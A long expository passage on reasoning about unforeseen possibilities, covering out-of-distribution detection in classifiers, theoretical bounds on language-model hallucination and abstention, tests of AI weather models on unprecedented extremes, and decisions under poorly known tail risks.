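A record of earlier surprises can help one reason about possibilities one cannot name. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin argued in 2013 that people who have repeatedly discovered possibilities they had overlooked should infer that there are more to come. In their model, a person's past experience of overlooking possibilities determines the probability of the catch-all, the category for everything the person cannot name. Karni and Vierø (2016) also extended their own theory to people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine.

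Suppose the food inspector's department files show that one past inspection in 100 had a cause outside her list, and that all the tests were positive in a third of those cases. This gives her the two missing numbers, a prior of 1% for the catch-all and a probability of one third for five positives if the catch-all is true. The catch-all's posterior is then about 95%, so she should check her equipment before closing the restaurant.

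She can make this calculation without thinking of contaminated strips, but it assumes that future surprises will resemble past ones. The files also contain only the overlooked causes that somebody eventually identified. If inspectors closed other restaurants because of bad strips and nobody found out, the files record those kitchens as careless, and the 1% is too low.

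## What do trained classifiers and language models do with unseen categories?

A food inspector who follows Wenmackers and Romeijn keeps a place on her list for explanations she hasn't thought of. A standard image classifier has no such place, so it divides all its probability among the labels in its training data, even when a new photograph fits none of them.

The classifier computes a score for each label and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called *softmax*:

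P(label) = e^(score of that label) / (sum of e^(score) over all labels)

Suppose a classifier's only labels are "cat" and "dog", and it gives a photograph of a swan scores of 6 and 1. Softmax gives "cat" a probability of e^6 / (e^6 + e^1), or 99.3%, and "dog" gets the other 0.7%. Scores of −1 and −6 would produce the same result, because only the difference between the scores matters. Two low scores might indicate that the photograph shows neither animal, but softmax discards that information.

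The 99.3% could be a good answer to the narrower question of which animal the photograph shows, given that it shows one of the two. Every training photograph meets that condition because it has one of the two labels. Engineers usually train classifiers with the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes a probability near zero for the correct label. Since the correct label is always one of the two, training never tests the classifier on anything else.

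### Adding an entry for "unknown"

In 2013 Walter Scheirer and colleagues formally defined *open-set recognition*, the task of labelling familiar kinds of things and rejecting unfamiliar ones. An ordinary classifier divides the space of possible images among the categories it knows, so it gives every image a familiar label, however far the image is from any training example. Scheirer's group proposed penalizing classifiers for assigning known labels to regions far from their training examples.

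Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult adapted the idea to neural networks in 2016. Their method, *OpenMax*, works in four steps:

1. For each label, average the scores of the training photographs that the network labels correctly.
2. Measure how far those photographs lie from the average, and fit a distribution from extreme value theory to the largest distances.
3. If a new photograph lies unusually far from a label's average, reduce that label's score and give the difference to an extra entry for "unknown".
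4. Apply softmax to all the entries, including "unknown".

If OpenMax lowers the swan's "cat" score from 6 to 2, "unknown" gets a score of 4. The probabilities become 84% for "unknown", 11% for "cat" and 4% for "dog". But if the network gives the swan scores typical of cats, OpenMax will also label it a cat.

In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, give one class almost 100% probability far from the training data. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into regions, and within each region every score changes at a constant rate. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually stays in a single region. If the "cat" score rises by 3 per step there and the "dog" score by 2, the gap grows by 1 per step, so the softmax probability of "cat" approaches 100%. The theorem covers almost every direction, but only inputs that grow without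 limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly explain the swan.

### When foreign images look more probable

Another approach is to train a *generative model*, which learns how probable different images are, and then reject improbable ones. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 that this can fail badly. Their models, trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs.

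This can happen when foreign images vary less than familiar ones. Suppose each pixel value in the familiar images follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, while the foreign images have the same average but a standard deviation of 0.1. The foreign values cluster near the peak of the familiar curve, so their log probability density under that curve is about 0.5 higher on average. A small colour image has 3,072 such values. If they are independent, a foreign image's total log density is about 1,500 higher, even though the small spread of its values makes it easy to identify as foreign.

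Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath argued in 2021 that errors in the learned probabilities better explain why models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles give high probability to pictures of house numbers. A perfect model of those photographs would give pictures of house numbers hardly any probability. Zhang and her colleagues also proved that no detector can guarantee better results than chance without an assumption about which foreign images might turn up. For example, if a detector accepts 95% of familiar images, a foreign source could produce only images of the kind it accepts, and the detector would miss all of them.

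In 2022 Zhen Fang and colleagues studied when a program trained only on familiar examples can learn to detect foreign inputs reliably. They proved that it can't if familiar and foreign inputs overlap, but can in some restricted settings. Mossel and Ohannessian's theorem about the missing mass led to a similar conclusion, that guarantees about what the data lack require an assumption from outside the data.

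### Why detectors still miss so much

An *out-of-distribution input* is of a kind that the training data did not contain. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the most popular detectors don't measure whether an image is such an input. Some detectors flag an image if the classifier is unsure of its label. Others flag an image if its *features*, the internal measurements from which the classifier computes its scores, are far from those of the training images.

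A classifier's features can fail to reveal an unseen category because the classifier learns only the distinctions needed to separate the categories it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. Given a random dog image and a random image from a familiar category, a feature-based detector rated the dog as more unfamiliar only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

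A classifier's uncertainty about the label is an unreliable sign that an image is foreign. A familiar photograph may show two things on the list, such as a keyboard and a mouse, so the classifier divides the probability between them. A foreign photograph may strongly resemble one thing on the list, which leaves the classifier with little uncertainty. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that let 95% of familiar images pass, and on average more than 60% of the foreign images passed too. That is a poor result, but flagging 5% of images at random would let 95% of the foreign ones through, so the uncertainty does contain some information.

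Li and colleagues also tested several remedies:

- *An extra class for "other".* They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in "other", but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes.
- *Training the classifier to be unsure about a set of foreign images.* This improved detection on most tests. However, it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images, which the classifier should still recognize.
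- *Measuring uncertainty about the network's own parameters.* This uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, and detection got worse. More photographs of cats and dogs help to locate the boundary between them, just as more European swans improve the estimate for Europe, but they provide little information about anything else.
- *Larger models and more data.* Detection improved slowly. In a hard test, the features of the largest model, which had learned from images across the internet, still left more than 5% error that no feature-based method could remove.

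The paper's diagnosis applies to generative models as well. The probability that an image x is foreign depends on a ratio:

P(x given a foreign source) / P(x given the familiar source)

A generative model estimates only the denominator. Estimating the numerator requires some idea of what foreign images look like, just as the food inspector needed the probability of five positive tests under "something else". Li and colleagues recommend that developers first decide whether a classifier should reject unusual inputs or handle them well. For example, a hospital that buys a new scanner wants its classifier to keep working on the new images, so flagging them all as foreign would be a mistake.

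Vision-language models can match a photograph with any labels a user types in, but they still choose from that list. Dimity Miller and colleagues tested such models in 2024 and found that they often gave an object one of the supplied labels when none was correct. Making the list longer didn't solve the problem, and it made the models worse at recognizing the objects that were on it.

### "Some kind of bird"

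A classifier with labels at several levels can give a less specific answer when no species fits. In 2012, Jia Deng and colleagues developed a method that arranges the labels in a tree, adds up the probabilities below each branch, and rewards a correct answer according to how much it narrows down the possibilities.

Suppose a classifier knows four birds and four mammals. Naming one of the eight species correctly narrows the possibilities by a factor of eight, which is worth 3 bits. "Bird" halves them, which is worth 1 bit, and "animal" is worth nothing. Shown a swan, the classifier gives "duck" 40%, the three other birds 55% together and the mammals 5%. "Bird" therefore gets 95%. The method picks the answer with the largest value of

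(reward + λ) × probability

where λ determines how much being right counts relative to being specific. At λ = 0, "duck" wins with 1.2 against 0.95 for "bird". At λ = 1, "bird" wins with 1.9 against 1.6. Above λ = 19, the method retreats to "animal". Engineers set λ by testing the classifier on familiar images until it reaches the accuracy they want.

That accuracy holds for images like the ones in the test, and a swan isn't one of them. In 2018 Kibok Lee and colleagues addressed unseen species more directly, in work on *hierarchical novelty detection*. One of their methods resembles the leave-one-out derivation of the Good-Turing estimate. During training, it treats a known species as missing from the tree and trains the network to place that species' photographs under the nearest remaining branch. The network learns from ducks and herons to give the answer "a bird, but none of the known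 ones" before it is shown a swan. This helps if new species differ from known ones roughly as known species differ from each other, which is again an overhypothesis.

People choose how the tree divides things into categories. Rastegar, Doughty and Snoek argue in *Learn to Categorize or Categorize to Learn?* (2023) that an image has no single correct category. A photograph of a fruit bat also shows a bat and a mammal, and a classifier may lose marks for an answer more precise than the official label. Their program learns a tree from the images and gives each image a string of zeros and ones that records its path from the root. Images in the same category have strings that begin the same way, and a longer shared beginning means a narrower category. The program can therefore group images of new kinds as well as reject them, although someone still has to decide how narrow a useful category is.

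### Why every sentence gets some probability

A language model applies softmax to *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Because e raised to any score is positive, every token gets a positive probability after every context. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. Teh's n-gram model gave zero probability to any word outside its vocabulary, but modern vocabularies include short pieces that can spell out any word.

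Language models therefore satisfy Cromwell's rule for text, but the rule guarantees very little. If each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of at least one in a billion, the whole sentence is only guaranteed a probability of at least one in 10^90. Many programs that generate text also discard the least probable tokens at each step, which sets their probabilities to zero.

The probability of a sentence also differs from the probability that the sentence is true. Writers seldom mention that a swan is white, because readers expect it. The word "black" may therefore follow "the swan was" more often in books than black swans occur among swans. A model that predicts the books perfectly will reproduce that imbalance.

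A language model that gives every sentence a positive probability also gives one to false sentences. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that this would hardly matter if the probabilities were tiny, so they looked for a minimum rate of *hallucination*, the generation of plausible but false statements.

### Facts that appear only once

Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that the training text contains no errors and that the model is *calibrated*. Roughly, this means that if we group statements by how probable the model makes them, each group comes up as often in the model's output as in the source of the training text. The argument then runs as follows:

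1. The share of training facts that appear exactly once is the Good-Turing estimate of how often the next fact from the same source would be new.
2. A calibrated model gives unseen statements about as much probability as the source does.
3. Nothing in the training text separates the true unseen statements from the false ones.
4. The false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so they get nearly all of that probability.

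If half the posts about people's lunches describe something mentioned nowhere else, about half of a calibrated model's statements about lunches should be false. The argument doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, or to facts that the training text repeats. Kalai and Vempala note that most published articles appear in many lists and indexes, so invented references, a notorious kind of hallucination, need a different explanation.

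Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They begin with a link between generating statements and judging them. Suppose there are V valid statements and E plausible false ones, and we use the model as a judge that accepts a statement if its probability is above 1/E. The judge can make two kinds of error:

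- *It accepts false statements.* Each of these has a probability above 1/E. If the judge accepts a tenth of all the false statements, the model therefore generates them more than 10% of the time.
- *It rejects valid statements.* If these make up 10% of the source text, a calibrated model also generates rejected statements 10% of the time. The valid ones have a probability of at most 1/E each, or V/E in total, and the rest are false.

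The model's rate of false statements is at least the sum of the two error rates, minus V/E and minus any miscalibration. A judge can't recognize a birthday that was missing from its training text, so a calibrated model will get such birthdays wrong.

For arbitrary facts, the paper proves that with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that answer a question found nowhere else in the data, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays m is 364. If s is 20% and there are 100 million examples, the error rate of a calibrated model is at least 18%. With 10,000 examples the third term alone is 90%, and the formula guarantees nothing.

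The share s is a fraction of all observations, not of distinct facts, because people ask about well-known birthdays more often than obscure ones. In the bird log, 15 of the 40 species appeared once, which is 37.5% of the species but only 1.5% of the sightings, so the equivalent of s is 1.5%. Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient method whose error rate barely exceeds s, so facts seen once need not push a calibrated model's error rate much above s.

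Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on simple models trained on 10,000 film records, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. The models generated each entry from only the one before it, so they could combine one film's director with another film's genre. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%. It rose about half as fast as the share because miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration.

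They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. In tests that included fine-tuned language models, this reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The result supports the predicted trade-off between calibration and avoiding false statements, and it gives a reason to reconsider the common practice of removing all duplicates from training text.

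### What the bound assumes

Das and Srivastava (2026) explain in *Innovation* that Kalai and Vempala's proofs define a fact as any statement the source could produce. When the source is Wikipedia, a true statement counts as a hallucination if Wikipedia would never contain it.

Das and Srivastava also show that giving up calibration isn't enough to avoid false statements. They define *innovation* as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Suppose one unseen statement in a million is true and the model can't tell which. If 10% of its output is new, almost all of that 10% will be false, whether or not the model is calibrated. Within this framework, a model can avoid false statements only by repeating its training data. One of the original bounds became useless for very large training sets, but their version still applies there, so enough data wouldn't solve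 the problem.

The conclusion depends on all unseen statements being equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays, but a hierarchical model is designed to learn patterns that make some unseen statements more likely than others. Someone who has learned that swan populations are uniform in colour, and has seen one black swan on a river, can probably predict the colour of the next swan there. The bound therefore applies to facts without a pattern, and we can't use it to work out how many of a model's errors concern such facts.

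Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer a different explanation, under which a model may state falsehoods even if it has seen every fact. They treat the model as a memory of limited size that must separate a small set of facts from a vast number of plausible non-facts. A memory that accepts every fact and wrongly accepts a share ε of the non-facts needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. An ε of 1% takes about 6.6 bits, but with a million facts among a trillion plausible statements, the memory would accept about 10 billion falsehoods. Reducing that to a million falsehoods, one for each fact, takes about 20 bits per fact.

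When memory is limited, the best strategy under the logarithmic score is provably to be confident about all the facts and equally confident about some of the non-facts. In experiments, small networks trained on random strings and language models trained on book identification numbers showed the same tendency. This could help explain why language models invent references, which the share of facts seen once does not explain. Letting a model look facts up in a database might reduce the problem, since the model wouldn't have to store them.

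### Learning to say "I don't know"

Neither theory implies that false statements are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions from a fixed table and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated in their sense, because it doesn't reproduce the distribution of its training text. Their bound applies to *base models*, which have learned only to predict text. Developers then train these models further to answer questions, which can reduce hallucination but make the models less calibrated.

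Kalai and colleagues think that hallucinations survive this stage partly because of how developers score models. In nine of the ten popular tests they examined, "I don't know" earned no points, the same as a wrong answer. A random guess at a birthday is right once in 365 tries, so guessing scores better on average than "I don't know". They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses 3 points and a right one earns 1, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

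*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, gives an example from a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. When the questions included the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two. The researchers also had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Every model then gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

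Asking a model about categories that don't exist directly tests whether it will decline to answer. For *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) made up 200 names of bacteria, such as *Solispira lumina*, and asked 57 language models released between 2023 and 2025 how much they knew about each one. They told the models to reply "NA" if a species wasn't real. About a third of the answers claimed some knowledge anyway. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model.

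The range shows that training can largely remove this behaviour, though it can also make a model reject more real species. GPT-5-nano, for example, replied "NA" for about twice as many real species as most other models did. Guo and Li's theory predicts this trade-off for any model with limited memory, because a stricter threshold rejects more facts as well as more falsehoods.

### Estimating the blind spot in advance

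All these methods judge one input or one answer at a time. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose measuring how much of a system's future work will involve situations that its training data barely cover. They divide the situations into *states* and choose a threshold τ. The *blind-spot mass* is then

B(τ) = total probability of all states seen fewer than τ times

At τ = 1, the blind-spot mass is the missing mass. At higher thresholds, it also includes states with only a few examples. The researchers applied it to wrist sensors that recognize activities such as walking, and to the records of 275 hospital admissions, which they sorted by main diagnosis. At τ = 5, the blind-spot mass was about 95% in both datasets.

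The researchers present this as a Good-Turing method, but they calculated the results by giving each state its observed share of the data. States that never occurred then get zero, so the blind-spot mass at τ = 1 is zero for any data set. In the bird log, 15 species appeared once and five appeared twice. At τ = 2, their calculation gives 1.5%. Good-Turing gives 2.5%, with 1.5% for the unseen species and 1% for those seen once. In general, the observed shares at one threshold give the same total as Good-Turing at the next lower threshold, so a proper Good-Turing figure at τ = 5 would be 95% or higher.

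The choice of states has a much larger effect. In a public data set of 1,533 short sensor recordings, the researchers first used 14 activities as states. Adding the tilt of the sensor made 44 states, and adding the intensity of movement made 78. The average number of recordings per state fell from about 110 to 20, and the blind-spot mass rose even though the recordings were the same. If we described every hospital admission in enough detail to make it unique, the blind-spot mass would be 100% at any threshold above 1. The recordings came from two people and overlapped in time, so they are far from independent.

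A system can perform well despite a large blind spot. Pal and colleagues write overall accuracy as a weighted average of the accuracy on well-covered states and on the rest. If the blind-spot mass is 95%, a system that is right 99% of the time on well-covered states and 90% of the time on the rest is right 90.5% of the time overall. The blind-spot mass limits accuracy only if the system does badly on rare states, which developers have to test separately. The calculation holds only if future cases come from the same source as the records, so it doesn't account for a disease that first reaches the hospital after the 275th admission.

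## Can AI weather models forecast events beyond their training record?

Unlike a classifier with a fixed list of labels, an AI weather model can produce a pressure or temperature that never occurred in its training data. Researchers can test whether it does so at the right time more easily than they can answer most questions about unseen events. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and usually from about 40 years of it. Researchers can delete the strongest storms from that record, train a model on the rest and test it on a strong storm. They can also compare the model's forecasts with those of physics-based models, which calculate the weather from equations and so don't need examples of an event to simulate it.

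A typical AI weather model takes in the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. It then uses that prediction as the next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps. In this field, a gray swan is an event more extreme than anything in the training data.

### Withholding the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained a model called FourCastNet on five versions of the record from 1979 to 2015. The lower the pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm, so they used pressure, measured in hectopascals (hPa), to decide what to remove:

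- *Full.* The whole record.
- *No strong cyclones.* They removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. This took out a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5.
- *Control.* They removed a quarter of the data at random but kept all the strong cyclones.
- *One ocean.* In two further versions, they removed strong cyclones from only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic.

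The researchers trained five models on each version and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Starting each model from 51 slightly different states of the atmosphere gave 255 forecasts per storm.

Hurricane Lee's pressure fell to about 960 hPa in 2023. Almost all forecasts from the full and control versions of the model fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first and then slowly strengthening. The pressure in those forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for all five days, so the error at Lee's peak was at least 20 hPa. Lee's pressure fell 28 hPa below that training set's limit of 988 hPa, while the forecasts went less than 8 hPa below it.

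The other storms gave similar results. When forecasts started from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, the model weakened it towards the range it had learned from. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

The control models did about as well as the full ones, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the failure. Routine checks would not have revealed it, because all three versions were about equally accurate on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the strong ones. A forecaster who relied on those scores would have expected a moderate storm and had no warning that the forecast was wrong.

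The model's training data included pressures below 988 hPa, because storms outside the tropics often reach them. In *Forecasting the Unseen*, an article for SIAM News, Sun and colleagues explain why these examples didn't help. Very low pressure goes with very strong wind in the tropics, but the two are only loosely connected at higher latitudes, where a different process drives the storms. The model therefore had no examples of the two together.

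The experiment covers one model and one kind of storm, mainly because training takes so much computation. Each of the model's 25 versions took about a week to train on four specialised chips. Sun and colleagues expect the same failure in newer models that learn in the same way, but accept that models might be able to learn other kinds of extreme weather from weaker examples.

### New here or new everywhere

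The models trained without strong cyclones in one ocean did much better there than the models trained without any strong cyclones. They forecast that every storm tested there would strengthen, and for many storms they forecast pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they were about as good as the models trained on the full record. Some of the remaining gap may be due to having fewer examples, since about half of the data removed to exclude all strong cyclones came from the Western Pacific.

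FourCastNet seems to have learned something about tropical cyclones that holds in both oceans. It could have learned separate rules for each, since its inputs implicitly reveal where a storm is and it wasn't designed to share knowledge between oceans the way a hierarchical model shares it between groups.

The University of Chicago's October 2026 announcement, *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, concerns a storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. About 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 km on each side. The most that area had received in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined three AI models' forecasts of the storm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS both forecast a peak above 50 mm. FuXi got the timing right but forecast only about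 25 mm.

The paper distinguishes two ways a model could get this right. It could *extrapolate* from weaker storms around Dubai or *translocate*, which means applying what it learned from equally strong storms elsewhere. Translocation was possible because storms with similar dynamics had brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

To test this, the researchers trained GraphCast further on altered data. They capped the rainfall in similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm and left Dubai's record unchanged. The new forecast for Dubai dropped to just above 30 mm, although the model still predicted the wind and pressure patterns correctly.

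This is good evidence that the original forecast depended on rainfall data from other places. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate, because the experiment capped the rain instead of leaving the storms out. The model learned from the altered data that such storms never bring more than 30 mm, so even a model that had learned a general rule linking moisture to rain would have unlearned it. Sun and colleagues say that an unambiguous test would require training GraphCast from scratch without those storms, which was too expensive.

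A model can forecast too little rain even when its training data include a stronger storm from elsewhere. In a test on five of the heaviest rainstorms of this type from 2020 to 2023, each with 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. This is partly because such storms are rare and partly because neural networks tend to learn large patterns better than small ones, which smooths out local peaks. For some models, the smoothing gets worse the further ahead they forecast. FuXi's forecast for Dubai rose from about 25 mm five days ahead to 44 mm one day ahead, so the event's rarity can't have been its main difficulty.

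We should therefore ask whether an "unprecedented" event is new only to its location or new to the whole training set. Dubai's rain was new to Dubai, while a Category 5 cyclone was new to the FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones from any region. We can't distinguish these cases using local statistics alone. An event elsewhere should count as a precedent only if it works by the same physical mechanism. Otherwise, the deep winter storms of the North Atlantic would count as precedents for a hurricane.

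### Record heat, cold and wind

Case studies don't show how often the models fail. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2020 in which the weather at a point on land outside Antarctica broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and calendar month. (This is not the Zhang whose team modelled the Pacific Northwest heatwave.) They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. There were far fewer separate events, since one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points and on several days.

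One study compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with the European centre's main physics-based forecast, HRES. Across all the data, the AI models generally had smaller errors, except that Pangu-Weather did worse on temperature. For record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every forecast length, and its lead was largest for forecasts a few days ahead or less. Heat records made up about one in 1,100 of the temperatures checked, so they hardly affect the overall score.

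The AI models forecast too few records, and those they did forecast were too mild. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if the forecasts were capped near the old maximum. Most of these events were of the "new here" kind. For example, a record warm January day in Siberia would be ordinary in July. Examples from other places and seasons evidently didn't remove the problem.

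Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair. The AI models it used give a single forecast and were trained to minimise the average squared error, so their best forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that in a certain weather pattern the temperature reaches 40 °C half the time and 36 °C the other half. A perfect model of this kind forecasts 38 °C. Another model always forecasts 40 °C. Over all such days, the first has an average squared error of 4 and the second 8. But on the days that reach 40 °C, the second model is exactly right and the first is 2 °C too cold.

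Zhang and colleagues knew of this danger and ran other tests. In one, they shifted each model's forecasts up or down by varying amounts, which should compensate for forecasts that are too cautious. HRES still predicted more of the records at the same false-alarm rate, so caution probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Wessel and colleagues avoid the problem by testing *probabilistic* models, which produce a whole set of possible forecasts. They compared two AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, with the European centre's own set of physics-based forecasts, for heat over land in 2022:

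| | Records hotter than every forecast in the set | Typical error of the average forecast on records |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 2.8–4.1 °C |
| Physics-based, with a statistical correction | 9–16% | 1.4–2.9 °C |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 1.4–2.9 °C |
| WeatherNext2 | 9–17% | 1.4–2.9 °C |

The ranges cover forecasts from half a day to five days ahead. The correction closes the gap in this table, so many of the misses occurred because the set of forecasts was too narrow. But both AI models still did better than the corrected forecasts on scores that also count false alarms. Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same history, but that now looks wrong, at least for heat.

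*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found a similar result for tropical cyclones. It tested three probabilistic models on 178 cyclones, and the two in operational use improved on the physics-based forecasts by more near the cyclones than over the globe as a whole. Neither result contradicts the FourCastNet experiment, because the researchers in that experiment removed every strong cyclone from the training data. Wessel and colleagues studied only one year, and they define a record using data that end in 2017, so training data from later years may already include a hotter example from the same place.

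The climate is also moving away from the training data. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) finds that several AI models underestimate today's temperatures, and that the midpoint of their training period is 25 to 30 years before the dates they were forecasting. In FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather, the error appeared almost only in the hottest forecasts.

### Adding simulated extremes

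Physics-based models can supply AI models with training examples of events that have never happened. According to a press release on GlobeNewswire (2026) about the SIAM News article, as few as five simulated extremes can substantially improve an AI model's forecasts of gray swans. The press release gives no figure for the improvement, so it is weaker evidence than the cyclone experiment. Hassanzadeh's conference abstract *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events* makes a similar claim and describes how to find the examples.

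Simulating the weather until a once-in-1,000-years event turns up would take a great deal of computing, but *rare-event sampling* reduces the amount needed. The physics-based model runs many simulations at once, and every so often the AI model estimates which of them are heading towards an extreme, such as a heatwave. The algorithm drops the others and continues with slightly altered copies of the promising ones. If it keeps a tenth of the simulations at each of three stages and makes ten copies of each, every final simulation counts for a thousandth of an ordinary one. If half of the final simulations produce the heatwave, its estimated probability is 1 in 2,000.

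The result is a probability for an event missing from the record. A good five-day forecast can predict such a storm once the atmosphere is heading that way, but it doesn't show an engineer how often such storms will occur. According to the abstract, the method's estimates closely match those from very long simulations. Those simulations also come from a physics-based model, so the match shows that the shortcut can replace them, but the probability is only as accurate as the model's physics. Extreme value theory similarly relies on an assumed shape for the tail.

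Other methods produce the event without estimating its probability. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to its starting conditions that would make it turn west and hit the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. They found a version with a minimum pressure more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Emergency planners can use such a storm as an exercise, but insurers would also need its probability to set a premium.

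### Keeping landmark storms for testing

In *More extreme weather is coming*, the Oxford physicist Shruti Nath (2026) proposes a standard test in which developers leave an agreed set of "iconic" extreme events out of the training data and use them only for testing. The set could include Hurricane Sandy and the Great Storm of 1987 in southern England. An event would qualify if it broke a record or was highly unusual, regardless of how well it had been forecast, so that people couldn't pick storms to make a particular model look good or bad. Nath also wants models to alert a human expert when conditions are far from their training data.

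The Dubai and cyclone results suggest that what else developers remove matters as much as the list itself. If they withhold Sandy but keep every other strong hurricane, a good forecast of its strength could come from translocation, though the test would still be useful for Sandy's rare westward turn. To test extrapolation, they would have to do as Sun and colleagues did and remove all storms of the same type that were at least as strong. They would also have to train a separate model for each type. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), which tests a storm generator on withheld storms, still calls it an open question whether models that learn from data can exceed the extremes in that data.

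All these experiments test familiar quantities, such as pressure, rain, temperature and wind, at unfamiliar values, and none tests a new kind of event. FourCastNet tracks 20 atmospheric variables, and if volcanic ash isn't one of them, the model can't forecast an ash cloud, no matter how many storms it is trained on. A physics-based model can't forecast one either until someone adds equations for ash.

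## How should one act on a probability that is small and poorly known?

A trader has agreed to pay 10,000 if the first swan on an unvisited coast turns out to be black. For a fee of 1, an insurer will take over the debt. To lose as little as possible on average, she should pay the fee if the probability of a black swan is above 1 in 10,000. The hierarchical model gives her 1 in 20,000 if she classes the coast with Europe, 1 in 10 if she treats its swans as a new population, and about 1 in 200 if she puts a 5% weight on their being a new population.

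| Probability of a black swan | Expected loss without insurance | Pay a fee of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.5% | 50 | Yes |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | Yes |

She has to choose between these probabilities only when they lead to different decisions. With the debt unchanged, all three justify paying a fee below 0.5, and none justifies paying a fee above 1,000. With the fee at 1, all three justify paying when the debt is above 20,000, and none does when it is below 10.

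### Changing the exposure

Taleb would tell the trader to change the bet rather than the estimate. His main advice for the fourth quadrant, where tails are heavy and the size of a loss matters, is to "clip" the tail by limiting the largest possible loss. If she renegotiates the debt down to 10, her expected loss is at most 1 under any of the three estimates, and a wrong estimate can't hurt her much. He points out that a slight error can ruin an investor with heavy debts, while one without debts can survive a large error.

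Taleb also recommends redundancy, such as savings and spare capacity. On one day in August 2007, Goldman Sachs had 24 times its average daily transaction volume, and he asks whether 29 times would have broken the system. Spare capacity costs money in ordinary years, but it helps against many different shocks, including those nobody has predicted.

For gains, *On the Plumage of Birds* recommends the opposite approach, which is to seek exposure to good surprises in fields such as science and venture capital, where the losses from failure are small and the gains from a rare success are large. An investor who puts 1 into each of 100 new companies can lose at most 100, and doesn't need to know which will succeed.

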